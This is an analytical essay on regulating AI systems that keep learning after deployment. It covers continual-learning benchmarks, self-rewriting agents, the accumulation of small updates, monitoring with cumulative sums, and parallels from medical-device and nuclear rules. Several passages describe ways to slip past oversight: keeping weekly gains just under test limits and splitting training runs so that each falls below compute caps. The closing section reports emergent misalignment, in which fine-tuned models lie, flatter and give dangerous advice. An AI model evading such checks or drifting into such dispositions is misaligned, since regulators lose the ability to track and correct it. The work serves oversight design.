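Suppose the assistant loses half a point a week. With approvals every six months, it would be 13 points worse just before each update and 6.5 points worse on average. If the regulator could approve an update every four weeks, the average loss would be 1 point. Much of the disagreement about freezing is therefore about how fast the regulator can approve updates and how fast conditions change in a particular trade.

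Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a legitimate way of learning, but object that updates then depend on what people know and when they find time to make them. They would let the system decide when and how to change, which is what opponents of closed-loop AI want to prevent. They dispute the claim that fixed systems are safer because people can test them thoroughly, arguing that a fixed system either degrades, perhaps dangerously, or needs human intervention, which has risks of its own. They are right about degradation, since a safety camera that passed a test two years ago is not safe if its lens has since clouded and it no longer recognises people. But they don't show that human intervention is riskier than leaving the system to update itself. Lyft, by their account, found it difficult to trust an algorithm that could update itself, and tested it extensively before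 using it everywhere. They also recommend continuous monitoring, with a fallback version ready in case the learning system goes wrong.

Like freezing, the other proposals can sacrifice the benefits of learning. A contractive rule makes a system forget what it learned, and a company that is liable for whatever its product becomes may prefer to switch off the learning. Some products would lose less than others. Behdin and colleagues point out that a checkers program that plays perfectly has nothing left to learn. They also advise companies to check, before investing in continual learning, whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. It is none of these for the retailer, because the Sunday job takes 90 minutes and the assistant could look up prices and new models in a catalogue that staff keep current. The retailer would lose very little by waiting, as long as somebody can approve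 the adapter within a day or two.

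## How much capability learning after deployment has added so far

How strict a test needs to be depends on how much capability systems gain by learning after deployment. If the retailer's assistant learns little more than product names and common faults, a loose test is enough and there is little danger for a freeze to prevent. But if ordinary use can make a system far more capable, dangerous growth could happen even between strict tests. Most benchmarks don't measure this gain because testers reset the model before each question, so it can't use what it learned from earlier ones.

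### Six jobs with something to learn

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) separated a system's starting ability from what it learned through experience. They built six series of tasks, each with a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by doing the tasks. In one series, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if it took fewer queries. After question 20 the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

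The other series involve forecasting furniture sales, playing poker against opponents with fixed habits, fixing bugs in two software projects, mapping radio transmitters, and estimating patients' survival from several medical studies.

Each system went through every series in two ways. In one it kept its experience, and in the other the researchers reset it after each task. They then calculated

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

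Suppose a system scores 0.40 when reset and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%.

The best system in the study averaged 25.4% across the six series. It used the simplest method, keeping the entire conversation in the model's context window. The table compares the methods on the two models that the researchers tested most widely.

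| What carries over between tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| A notepad that the model edits | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Facts that the Mem0 software extracts and retrieves | not tested | 20.2% |
| A playbook of lessons (the ACE method) | not tested | 8.6% |
| The conversation inside a coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |

More elaborate memory mostly didn't help. With GPT-5.4, the playbook cost more than three times as much per run as keeping the conversation, and gained less than half as much. Small differences in the table mean little, because the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, listed somewhat different averages for the same twelve systems in November 2026. The best gain on the leaderboard was 24.1%, and GPT-5.4 with a notepad gained 15.6%.

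The gains were also uneven. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database, but averaged less than 9% on the other four series. The top-ranked system hardly improved at poker, bug fixing or the medical studies. On sales, its score had risen by the third forecast and then stayed about level.

Some of the failures were basic. AI Engineer's *Beyond Static Intelligence* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Asawa, describes an agent that took its score to mean its sales forecast was too high. It lowered the forecast, decided the new one was too low, and went back to the first instead of trying a figure in between.

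More capable models did not necessarily learn more. With the whole conversation in context, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, while the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%.

These gains consist mostly of stored facts about a particular setting. Asawa and colleagues chose patterns that are not general skills so that a stronger model would not be mistaken for a better learner. Knowing which column holds the price is much like knowing the retailer's product list. If a tester gave the frozen reference a page describing the database, much of the gain on that series would probably disappear. The benchmark therefore measures routine adaptation better than capability growth, and even a perfect score would not show that a system had become more generally capable.

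It also leaves out an important kind of learning, since none of the twelve systems updated its weights.

### Eight methods on a small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) compared eight methods, including some that update the model's weights, mostly on the roughly 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Two methods rewrite the model's instructions or a playbook, two use supervised fine-tuning, two use reinforcement learning, and two compress what the model has read. A typical training stage used 500 examples and took at most an hour on eight H100s, which is about the size of the retailer's Sunday job.

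The researchers first taught the model three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, financial calculations and biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions, raised performance on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. With SDFT, a fine-tuning method, the model ended at or above its original score in all three subjects. SDFT uses the previous version of the model as a teacher, which discourages large changes. The compression methods showed no steady improvement.

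GEPA's gain came from better use of existing ability, since changing the instructions was enough to produce it. SDFT's gains are harder to classify because answers in the wrong format scored zero even when their content was right. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning the required format.

Next, the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Several methods seemed to damage what the model already knew, but most of the damage disappeared when the researchers removed "changes" that were only edits to formatting or wording and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. Before these corrections, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 under SDFT. The model also learned little. On the changed facts in the last stage, the two reinforcement-learning methods reached about 0.22, compared with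 0.17 for the untrained model, and supervised fine-tuning added almost nothing. For facts like these, the retailer would do better with a searchable catalogue.

The third experiment asked the model to read companies' annual reports and predict whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. The researchers trained it on one year of reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. With SDFT, its accuracy on years it had not yet trained on rose from around 50%, which is no better than guessing, to about 62%. This gain may not reflect a new skill, because a real skill at reading reports should also have raised its accuracy on past years, which stayed around 50%. Few future years were left to test by the end of the sequence, so the gain may have more to do with those particular years than with any change in the model.

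The last experiment came closest to ordinary deployed use. An agent had to carry out a chain of steps in an email application, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. The researchers tested only two methods here:

- A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%.
- The 8-billion-parameter model failed every chain of three or more steps until the researchers fine-tuned it on successful attempts by a stronger agent. It then completed 40% of three-step chains, but only 6.7% of ten-step ones.

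The playbook helped a model use abilities it already had. The fine-tuned model's rise from 0% to 40% looks much more like new ability, the sort of gain a ban on capability growth is meant to catch. But that model learned from a stronger agent's work, whereas the retailer's adapter learns only from the assistant's own work. A regulator would have good reason to ask whether any of an operator's training data came from a more capable system.

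### A model that writes its own training material

In the experiments so far, people decided how the model would learn. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let the model decide part of this for itself. Their method, called SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
2. The software trains an adapter on those statements.
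3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The software then trains the model to write more statements like the ones that led to the best answers.

The last step teaches the model to write better study notes. The table shows how many questions a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly after learning one passage and after learning 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
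|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before learning to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after learning to write better ones (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The 14.3-point gain on a single passage consists of stored facts. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could already understand with the text in front of it, so SEAL removed the need to look something up. The skill of writing useful notes was closer to a new ability, but it improved little after two rounds of training, and with 200 passages the better notes raised the score by only 2.8 points. When the model learned one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

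A second experiment used visual puzzles from ARC, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and a model with about a billion parameters. For each puzzle, the model chose how to vary the examples and which settings to use for training on them. It solved none of the puzzles without this training. With it, the model succeeded in 20% of attempts before it had practiced making these choices and in 72.5% afterward. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so these rates represent 8 and 29 successes out of 40.

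The researchers had also picked puzzles that the model could solve with suitable training, and it solved all eight when people chose the settings. SEAL therefore learned to elicit an ability that people already knew how to elicit. Since elicitation includes fine-tuning, a thorough tester would have found that ability in the original model.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that SEAL can only produce training data and settings, while a system could in principle modify itself with any program, including one that improves its scaffold.

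### A scaffold that rewrites itself

A system can also improve a great deal while its model stays the same. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent studied records of its failed tasks, proposed an improvement and rewrote its own code. The software tested each new version and archived those that could still edit code. Any archived version could become the parent of a new one, though better versions were more likely to be chosen. This let the search recover from changes that temporarily made an agent worse.

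After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. The full test gives a fairer estimate because choosing the best of many agents favors those that happened to do well on the tasks used in the search. The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

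The changes were ordinary software improvements. The agent learned to view selected lines instead of whole files, to replace text without rewriting everything around it, and to make several attempts and have a model pick the best. Such changes make better use of the model's existing ability. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by putting other models into the finished scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the new one, which had been developed using an older model. The improvements also carried over between tests. An agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

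A regulator that also gave the frozen reference the new scaffold would measure no gain. Testers who had to build their own scaffold for the reference might have measured almost none, because the best agent did about as well on SWE-bench as an open-source agent designed by people. But users would still have seen the system solve two and a half times as many problems, and no cap on training computation or adapter size would have applied.

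Zhang and colleagues don't know whether a longer run of the full system would have continued to improve. They expect the underlying model to set a limit, and a single run already took about two weeks. Progress slowed much earlier than in the full system in a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes and never used its own improvements.

Later systems have higher reported scores. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify partly by how well its descendants are likely to do, while Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools during a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% for two 2026 systems on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. These systems used different models, and the paper gives no starting scores for them, so the higher scores may come more from better models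 than from better self-modification. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, for which the paper gives both scores, rose from 17% to 53% on a different selection of tasks. More than one experiment has therefore found gains of 30 points or more from rewriting a simple scaffold, although a company that has already spent years on its scaffold would probably gain less.

### Products that learn from their users

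None of these experiments involved paying customers. Cursor Tab, the frequently retrained code-completion product, does have them. Combining the company's own figures, a 21% drop in suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate, gives

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

Programmers therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work. The main change was that the model stopped showing many suggestions they would have rejected. This makes the product less annoying, and predicting what a programmer wants may itself be a skill. But the figures don't show that the model could write harder programs, and the improvement could largely be a change in disposition. The figures also come from a single comparison, so they can't show whether later updates kept adding gains.

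General-purpose models are different. In a talk that Snorkel AI published as *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) in August, Asawa said that models are usually deployed with frozen weights and that any later adaptation happens in context. He thought that few systems that update their weights were ready for realistic tasks. In late November, the benchmark's leaderboard still included no systems that update their weights. Memory features were common, but retraining a chatbot's main weights on each day's conversations was not yet normal practice.

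### Will the limits last?

One reading of these results is that learning after deployment mostly fits a system to its surroundings. The systems learned where a database's prices were stored, what a passage said, or how to use better editing tools. Where a model seemed to gain a new ability, it had a stronger teacher. Even the large improvement from training on a single mathematics problem came mostly from better use of what the model had already learned. On this reading, a loose test would be enough for the retailer, as long as the regulator looked separately at changes to the scaffold.

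The other reading is that current systems learn badly because nobody has yet built them to learn well. Developers spend heavily on training a model, freeze it, and only then look for ways to let it adapt. Asawa proposes starting from scratch, with a training phase that teaches a model how to learn, followed by a deployment in which its weights keep changing. He expects another year or two of easy progress from methods that leave the weights unchanged, but thinks weight updates will matter most in the long run. His proposal does not yet have results to support it.

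Zweiger and colleagues also imagine agents that update their weights after each interaction, and Zhang and colleagues would like to let an agent rewrite the program that trains its model. Computing time is one obstacle to both. SEAL needs 30 to 45 seconds to try out a single set of notes, because it has to train and test a model each time. Forgetting may be harder to solve, since faster chips won't stop a model from losing old knowledge when it learns something new.

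The first reading describes the systems of 2026 better, but it rests on limited evidence about weight updates. The experiments that changed weights used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and ran for a few short stages. None let a leading model learn from its work for months, the case that worries supporters of a ban. How much such a model would gain is unknown.

None of the experiments tested for dangerous skills either. The most relevant result is the coding agent's improvement, which could help with attacking software as well as repairing it, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on attacks.

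A regulator could reasonably begin with a loose test for systems like the retailer's assistant. Keeping that test unchanged for the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* proposes would be much harder to justify. Someone would have to repeat experiments like these on the strongest deployed systems, with weight updates included, and the regulator would need the power to tighten the test if the gains grew.

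## How small permitted updates add up

Small gains can add up because the retailer's assistant gets a new adapter every week for as long as the retailer keeps it. Suppose each adapter makes the assistant 0.4 percentage points better at diagnosing faults than the one before. A rule that allows a gain of up to 1 point over the previous version would permit every update. After 52 updates, the assistant would be 20.8 points better than the version the regulator approved.

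This rule fails because it uses a *moving reference*, comparing each version with the previous one instead of the approved one. A limit of 3 points over the frozen reference gives a different result:

| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the frozen reference | Limit of 1 point over the previous version | Limit of 3 points over the frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.4 | 0.4 | Pass | Pass |
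| 7th | 0.4 | 2.8 | Pass | Pass |
| 8th | 0.4 | 3.2 | Pass | Fail |
| 52nd | 0.4 | 20.8 | Pass | Fail |

Real gains would probably shrink over time, since the easiest lessons come first. If each update added 5% less than the one before, the total after a year would be 7.4 points instead of 20.8, and the tenth update would break the 3-point limit. But an operator that sees its scores every week could keep its gains just below what the test allows. At 0.9 points a week, the moving reference would allow 46.8 points in a year.

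The table uses true gains, which testers can only estimate. A test with 1,950 questions has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. If the retailer has to show that the gain is below the limit even after adding this margin, the fourth update, with a true gain of 1.6 points, would have only an even chance of passing.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical statisticians call this kind of accumulation *bio-creep*. A new drug passes a trial by being not much worse than the current one, then becomes the standard for the next drug, which may be slightly worse again. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same thing would happen to diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating.

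Researchers simulated several approval policies for updates to diagnostic software. One compared each proposed version with the last approved version, and another compared it with the first. A third required each proposed version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and also limited the expected number of wrong approvals. An update had to improve sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) without making the other more than 5 percentage points worse.

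In one simulation, the maker kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, switching the two measures each time. Each version looked like an acceptable trade, but the software got worse overall. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the average sensitivity at the end of 50 runs.

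| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version and limit wrong approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |

The moving reference lost more than 7 points in the first simulation, and specificity fell by about as much. In the second simulation, the moving reference did best. Comparing with the first version worked badly there because that version was poor, so later versions could lose much of the software's gains and still look acceptable.

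A ban on capability growth is meant to stop scores from rising rather than falling, so the frozen reference is more suitable here than it was in the medical simulation. It would let the assistant slide back towards its January ability, which is bad for customers but isn't growth. Comparing with every approved version would be needlessly strict. If one poor update had made the assistant 2 points worse than in January, a 3-point limit over that version would allow a rise of only 1 point above the January score.

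### What a fixed reference costs

With a frozen reference, harmless gains use up the allowance. An adapter that makes the assistant slightly better at reading long warranties may also raise its score on a listed reasoning test, which leaves less of the allowance for later updates. The retailer might have to refuse a useful update in August because of harmless ones in March.

The allowance can also run out by chance. Suppose each update is equally likely to raise or lower the assistant's ability by 0.4 points. The assistant would still exceed the 3-point limit at some point during the year in about 27% of cases. Requiring the retailer to go back to an earlier version would deal with these cases at little expense, whereas a fine would punish the retailer for bad luck.

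When the allowance runs out, the retailer will ask for a new approval. If the regulator examines the eighth version, finds nothing dangerous and makes it the new frozen reference, the count starts again at zero. With a review after every eighth update, the retailer needs six new approvals in the year, and by the end of the year the assistant is still 20.8 points better than it was in January.

The reviews have some value, because a person looks at the system six times when otherwise no one would have. But if each reviewer sees only the gain since the last review, the reference still moves, but in larger steps. The regulator should therefore record both the gain since the last approval, which resets at each approval, and the gain since the first approval, which never resets. A reviewer in December could then see that she is being asked to approve the last 3 points of a 20-point rise.

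If the developer retires the main model, the regulator could test the old and new models on the same questions before the switch and carry the difference forward. Each switch adds some measurement error, so switches should be rare.

### The other four tests over the same year

A declared domain can grow one task at a time. Suppose an appliance retailer's assistant handles orders, refunds and faults in January. The retailer applies to add warranty claims in February, claims against suppliers in March, and supplier invoices in April. Bookkeeping is a natural next step, followed by writing small programs to check the books. If the regulator compares each application with the current domain, each change looks small. By December, though, an assistant first approved for customer service could be running the accounts department and writing its software.

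Permissions add up faster than tasks because they combine. Three tools make 3 pairs, while twelve make 66. Reading customer records and sending email may each be harmless alone, but an assistant that can do both can send a customer's address to a stranger. A regulator that reviews each new tool by itself will miss such combinations. It needs to review the tool together with everything the assistant can already use, and to compare the whole task list with the one it first approved.

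*The generality of gains* is hard to measure one update at a time. Suppose each weekly update adds 0.4 points on complaints, the trained task, and 0.1 points on untrained tasks. If the versions before and after an update differ on 10% of questions, the tester would need nearly 800,000 questions to detect the 0.1-point gain. After a year, the gain on untrained tasks is 5.2 points, and the tester can detect it against the frozen reference with about 290 questions, or about 580 if the versions differ on 20% of questions. The ratio of untrained to trained gains is 0.25 in both cases, but it is practical to measure only over the year.

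Caps on computation don't limit the total if they apply to each run separately. One hundred runs of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP would each fall just below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, but together they would use 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost ten times the draft's limit for post-training. The training article in the treaty by Scher and colleagues applies its limits to "any training run", and neither that article nor the definitions section requires adding up successive runs on the same model.

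An inspector could argue that a planned series of runs is really one run, because the draft's examples of training runs include repeated rounds of practice and training in stages. An operator would reply that it had started, finished and tested each run separately. Under the draft, countries may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to avoid monitoring, and adding an equivalent rule for training runs would settle the argument.

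The omission matters less for small operators than it looks from the total, because the series of runs would take about two years on the largest cluster allowed to stay unmonitored. It would take about a week in a declared data centre with 1,600 H100s, where inspectors might notice the activity but no single run would need their approval.

Counting all computation used on a model since its approval would close the gap and barely burden the retailer, which could run its Sunday job for more than ten years before having to report anything. The regulator would have to decide how to treat an operator that discards its adapter every week and trains a new one from the approved model. If the new adapter learns from conversations that last week's assistant produced, part of the earlier learning carries over, so the earlier runs should still count.

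*Reversibility* declines as updates build on one another. Suppose the retailer discovers in December that the tenth update, in March, taught the assistant something it shouldn't know. It can restore the ninth version, but would lose the 42 useful updates that followed the tenth. The retailer could afford to rerun those updates, but their training data came from conversations with an assistant that already had the unwanted skill, so staff would have to check or discard nine months of conversations.

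Each update was easy to reverse on the day the retailer installed it, and a drill that restored last month's version would have succeeded in any month of the year. The regulator should therefore sometimes ask the retailer to restore the approved version instead. Using that version to serve real customers for one day a year would show whether the staff and the ordering software still work with it.

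### Budgets for a whole year

The simplest remedy is a *cumulative budget*, a limit on the total change over a period. It works best for quantities that testers can add up exactly, such as computation, training steps or new permissions.

Adding up measured gains is much less reliable. A weekly comparison with 1,950 new questions has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the regulator adds the results of 52 such comparisons, each between neighbouring versions, the errors accumulate and give the total a standard error of about 5.2 points. A total of 8 points would be compatible with no gain. Comparing the last version directly with the frozen reference avoids this accumulation because it requires only one measurement.

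Wrong approvals also need a cap. If an update's true gain is exactly at the limit, a test based on a 95% confidence interval has a 2.5% chance of passing it. Over 52 such updates, the regulator should expect 1.3 wrong approvals. The stricter policy in the medical simulations caps this number in advance. Each test uses part of an error allowance, and the operator gets that part back once the test falls outside a fixed window. Feng and colleagues used an allowance of 0.2 wrong approvals and a window of 15 time points. To keep the expected number below 0.2 over a year of weekly updates, the retailer would need about 3,100 questions a week instead of 1,950.

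Without a window, the operator would eventually use up the allowance and could get no more updates approved. Feng and colleagues concluded that an automatic policy can't control errors indefinitely without blocking many useful updates. They suggest that experts might do a thorough analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. They also tested a policy that gives the manufacturer a larger error allowance whenever it proves that its software has improved. That makes sense for a diagnostic test, but a ban on capability growth would need to reduce the allowance when the system improves.

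The earlier methods' guarantees on the error rate also hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, as *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out. Feng and colleagues had simulated a case in which different versions looked better at different times. Their stricter policy ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the first version, left unchanged, would have had 77.3%. The retailer could have this problem if it tested updates on the current week's complaints, because an adapter trained in December may look excellent until the Christmas questions stop. A fixed set of questions from all seasons would be a safer test.

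Scheduled full tests limit how long growth can go unnoticed, but not how large it gets. With tests every six months, the assistant could gain 10.4 points before the first one. To keep the gain within 3 points at this rate, the regulator would need a full test every seven weeks. It can't know the rate beforehand, so it needs a low-effort way to tell when a full test is due.

### Summing small deviations with CUSUM

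Factories have a similar problem when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. No single bottle is obviously too full, but the average creeps up. One of the standard methods for noticing this is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total crosses a line:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − k)

For the assistant, x(t) is the gain over the frozen reference that the tester measures in week t, and k is a small allowance. The tester subtracts k every week, so the sum C tends to fall back to zero when nothing has changed and keeps rising if the gain stays above k. An alarm goes off when C exceeds a chosen threshold, h.

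Suppose the retailer applies this to its short Monday test of 200 questions, where each measured gain has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Let k be half of that, 1.1 points. A standard approximation gives the following trade between speed and false alarms:

| Alarm line h | Average time between false alarms if nothing has changed | Average time to notice a lasting gain of 2.2 points |
|---|---|---|
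| 6.7 | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| 8.9 | 6.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 11.2 | 18 years | 10 weeks |

Raising the alarm threshold from 6.7 to 8.9 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays a true alarm by only two weeks. This trade-off suits most operators, unless two weeks of unnoticed growth could be dangerous.

If the measurements contained no noise, the sum for the assistant that improves by 0.4 points a week would cross the middle line in the ninth week, when the true gain would be 3.6 points. A rule that used only the latest 200 questions would need a measured gain of about 4.4 points, which the assistant would reach in the eleventh week. That rule would also give a false alarm about every 40 weeks.

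The questions have to be new each week. If the retailer reused the same 200, and the current version happened to score above its true ability on them, the method would add the same error to the sum every Monday until the alarm went off. Tracking more capabilities also produces more false alarms. With twenty separate sums and the middle line, the retailer would get one about every 17 weeks, so it would do better to use the highest line and accept about one a year.

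CUSUM also misses any lasting gain smaller than the slack, which is acceptable if the slack is well below the official limit. An alarm should lead to a full comparison with the frozen reference before any decision to ban the update.

### How other regulators count small changes

American rules for medical devices address the accumulation of small changes. Before selling many kinds of device, a manufacturer must send the FDA a notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) tells manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version in their most recently cleared 510(k), however many smaller changes they have made since. They should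 submit a new 510(k) when the "cumulative effect of individual changes triggers the regulatory threshold for submission".

Two details of this guidance would suit a ban on capability growth. A significant effect may be positive or negative, so a large improvement also needs review. A new notification should also mention relevant earlier changes that didn't need one, so the reviewer can see the whole series. But the frozen reference resets each time the FDA clears a device, and later changes are then compared with the newly cleared version. The guidance isn't binding, and it leaves software changes to a companion document.

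The rule for American nuclear power plants is more permissive. Under section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, a plant's operator may change the plant without a licence amendment if the change stays within certain limits. For example, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the operator needs an amendment if the change would cause "more than a minimal increase in the frequency of occurrence of an accident" already evaluated in its safety report. A staff paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (1999), records that the commissioners had directed that the proposed rule allow minimal increases.

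The operator measures each increase against the final safety analysis report "(as updated)", which describes the plant with its earlier changes, so those changes become part of the baseline. A parallel rule in Part 53 of the same regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, makes this explicit by treating the report as including changes made since its last update. If "minimal" meant 1% (an invented figure), 52 successive increases of that size would raise the frequency of an accident by 68%.

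Operators must keep a written evaluation of each change they make without approval, and under NRC (2001) guidance they must report such changes at least once every 24 months. This gives the regulator a chance to notice a trend. It probably works well enough for a power plant, where a change takes engineers, parts and often a shutdown, but the retailer would install 104 adapters between two reports. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that bio-creep is a greater risk for software than for drugs because software updates are fast and easy to deploy.

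The FDA's approach is therefore the better model for weekly updates, as long as the regulator also keeps the original reference. The nuclear rule may change, because the NRC is revising its regulations under a May 2025 executive order.

### If the change is not gradual

Budgets are easiest to manage if an assistant that has used 1 point of its allowance after three months is likely to have used about 2 after six. Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons why a learning system might not behave this way, both from the mathematics of *dynamical systems*, which describes how a state changes step by step under a fixed rule.

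One is extreme sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, two almost identical states move apart exponentially:

d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

Here d(0) is the initial difference, d(t) is the difference after time t, and λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, which measures how fast the states separate. Suppose two copies of the assistant differ by a single note, worth 0.01 points on a test, and the difference doubles every week. The difference is 1.3 points after seven weeks, 2.6 after eight, and 5.1 after nine. A copy that had used less than half of a 3-point budget at week seven would exceed it by week nine. Measuring the initial difference ten times more accurately would extend a reliable forecast by only about three weeks.

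The other reason is that a system may have several *attractors*, stable states towards which it moves from different starting points. A Hopfield network, a simple kind of neural network that stores patterns, is a standard example. If it starts near one stored pattern it settles into that one, and its behavior there reveals nothing about the others. The assistant might similarly settle into either of two habits, passing difficult disputes to the staff or working them out alone. If staff tend to mark the second kind of conversation as good, each Sunday's training makes that habit stronger and harder to leave. A few unusual weeks could decide which habit it acquires, and the habit would remain after those weeks were over. (A change of this kind can affect dispositions as well as skills, and a budget for capability wouldn't record it.)

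Either problem can occur without the other. Randomness doesn't remove them, though it may push a system out of a weak attractor. An attacker could make both worse by searching for the inputs with the largest effect.

There is little evidence that deployed AI systems behave like this. Pacchiardi and colleagues call both problems "plausible" and say their frequency and severity are an empirical question. They note that memory and context involve complicated non-linear operations, that weight training can settle into many different states, and that even very simple learning programs can become chaotic when they interact with their surroundings. None of this shows that a customer-service assistant would behave this way. The learning experiments of 2025 and 2026 more often found gains that levelled off, although some gains appeared within a few training steps. Those experiments were too short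 to reveal slow divergence.

Evidence of safety will also be harder to get than evidence of danger. One pair of nearly identical copies that move far apart is enough to demonstrate sensitivity, but a thousand well-behaved copies can't rule it out for states that nobody has tried. The same is true of attractors. If one copy in fifty ends up in an unwanted state, a regulator that tests ten copies has an 82% chance of missing it. The regulator would have to test about 149 copies to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The retailer has only one shared assistant, but a developer whose product learns separately for each customer would need this kind of sampling.

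Sudden change would make input budgets less effective than any other safeguard. A limit on yearly computation or on the number of new notes is useful only if small inputs usually have small effects, and near the boundary between two attractors a single note could have more effect than all the others combined. Full tests would also be harder to schedule, because a regulator couldn't use the past rate of growth to decide when the next one is due. CUSUM would detect a large jump quickly, but only after it had happened.

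A limit on the gain over a frozen reference holds up better because it measures the system's current capability, however many updates produced it. Its value depends on testing updates before release. The retailer can easily do this for the Sunday adapter, but the assistant's notes take effect as soon as it writes them, so the retailer would have to hold new notes back until they had been through the same test.

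## Changes in goals and dispositions that capability tests miss

A system can keep the same score on every capability test while becoming more willing to deceive its users, flatter them or help them do harm. A limit on capability growth would not catch this change, whether the limit applies to one update or to a year of them, because the change is in what the system tends to do.

Better capability testing doesn't solve the problem, because testers who want a system's best performance treat refusals as an obstacle. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that pre-release evaluations already include versions without harmlessness training. Suppose the retailer's January assistant refuses 99 out of 100 requests for malicious code and the May assistant refuses only 54. With the refusals removed, both versions write working code for 80 of the requests. The capability delta is zero, although the May assistant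 is far more likely to help a criminal.

Much of the evidence that dispositions can shift in this way comes from models that researchers deliberately trained on harmful material. An assistant that learns from complaints about dishwashers encounters very little such material, so experiments with harmless data and ordinary use are more relevant to routine adaptation.

### Models trained on insecure code

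In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Training on secure code did not cause it, and in the original tests neither did training on insecure code written for educational purposes, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

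The size of the effect varies widely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a replication on nine open models where training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to only 0.68%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a broader comparison. They trained adapters for eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, and measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and help with dangerous requests. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

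shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is how often the original model misbehaves and r′ is how often the fine-tuned one does. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives averages over all the datasets for six of the models.

| Model | Shift towards misbehaviour | Change in capability (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
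| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
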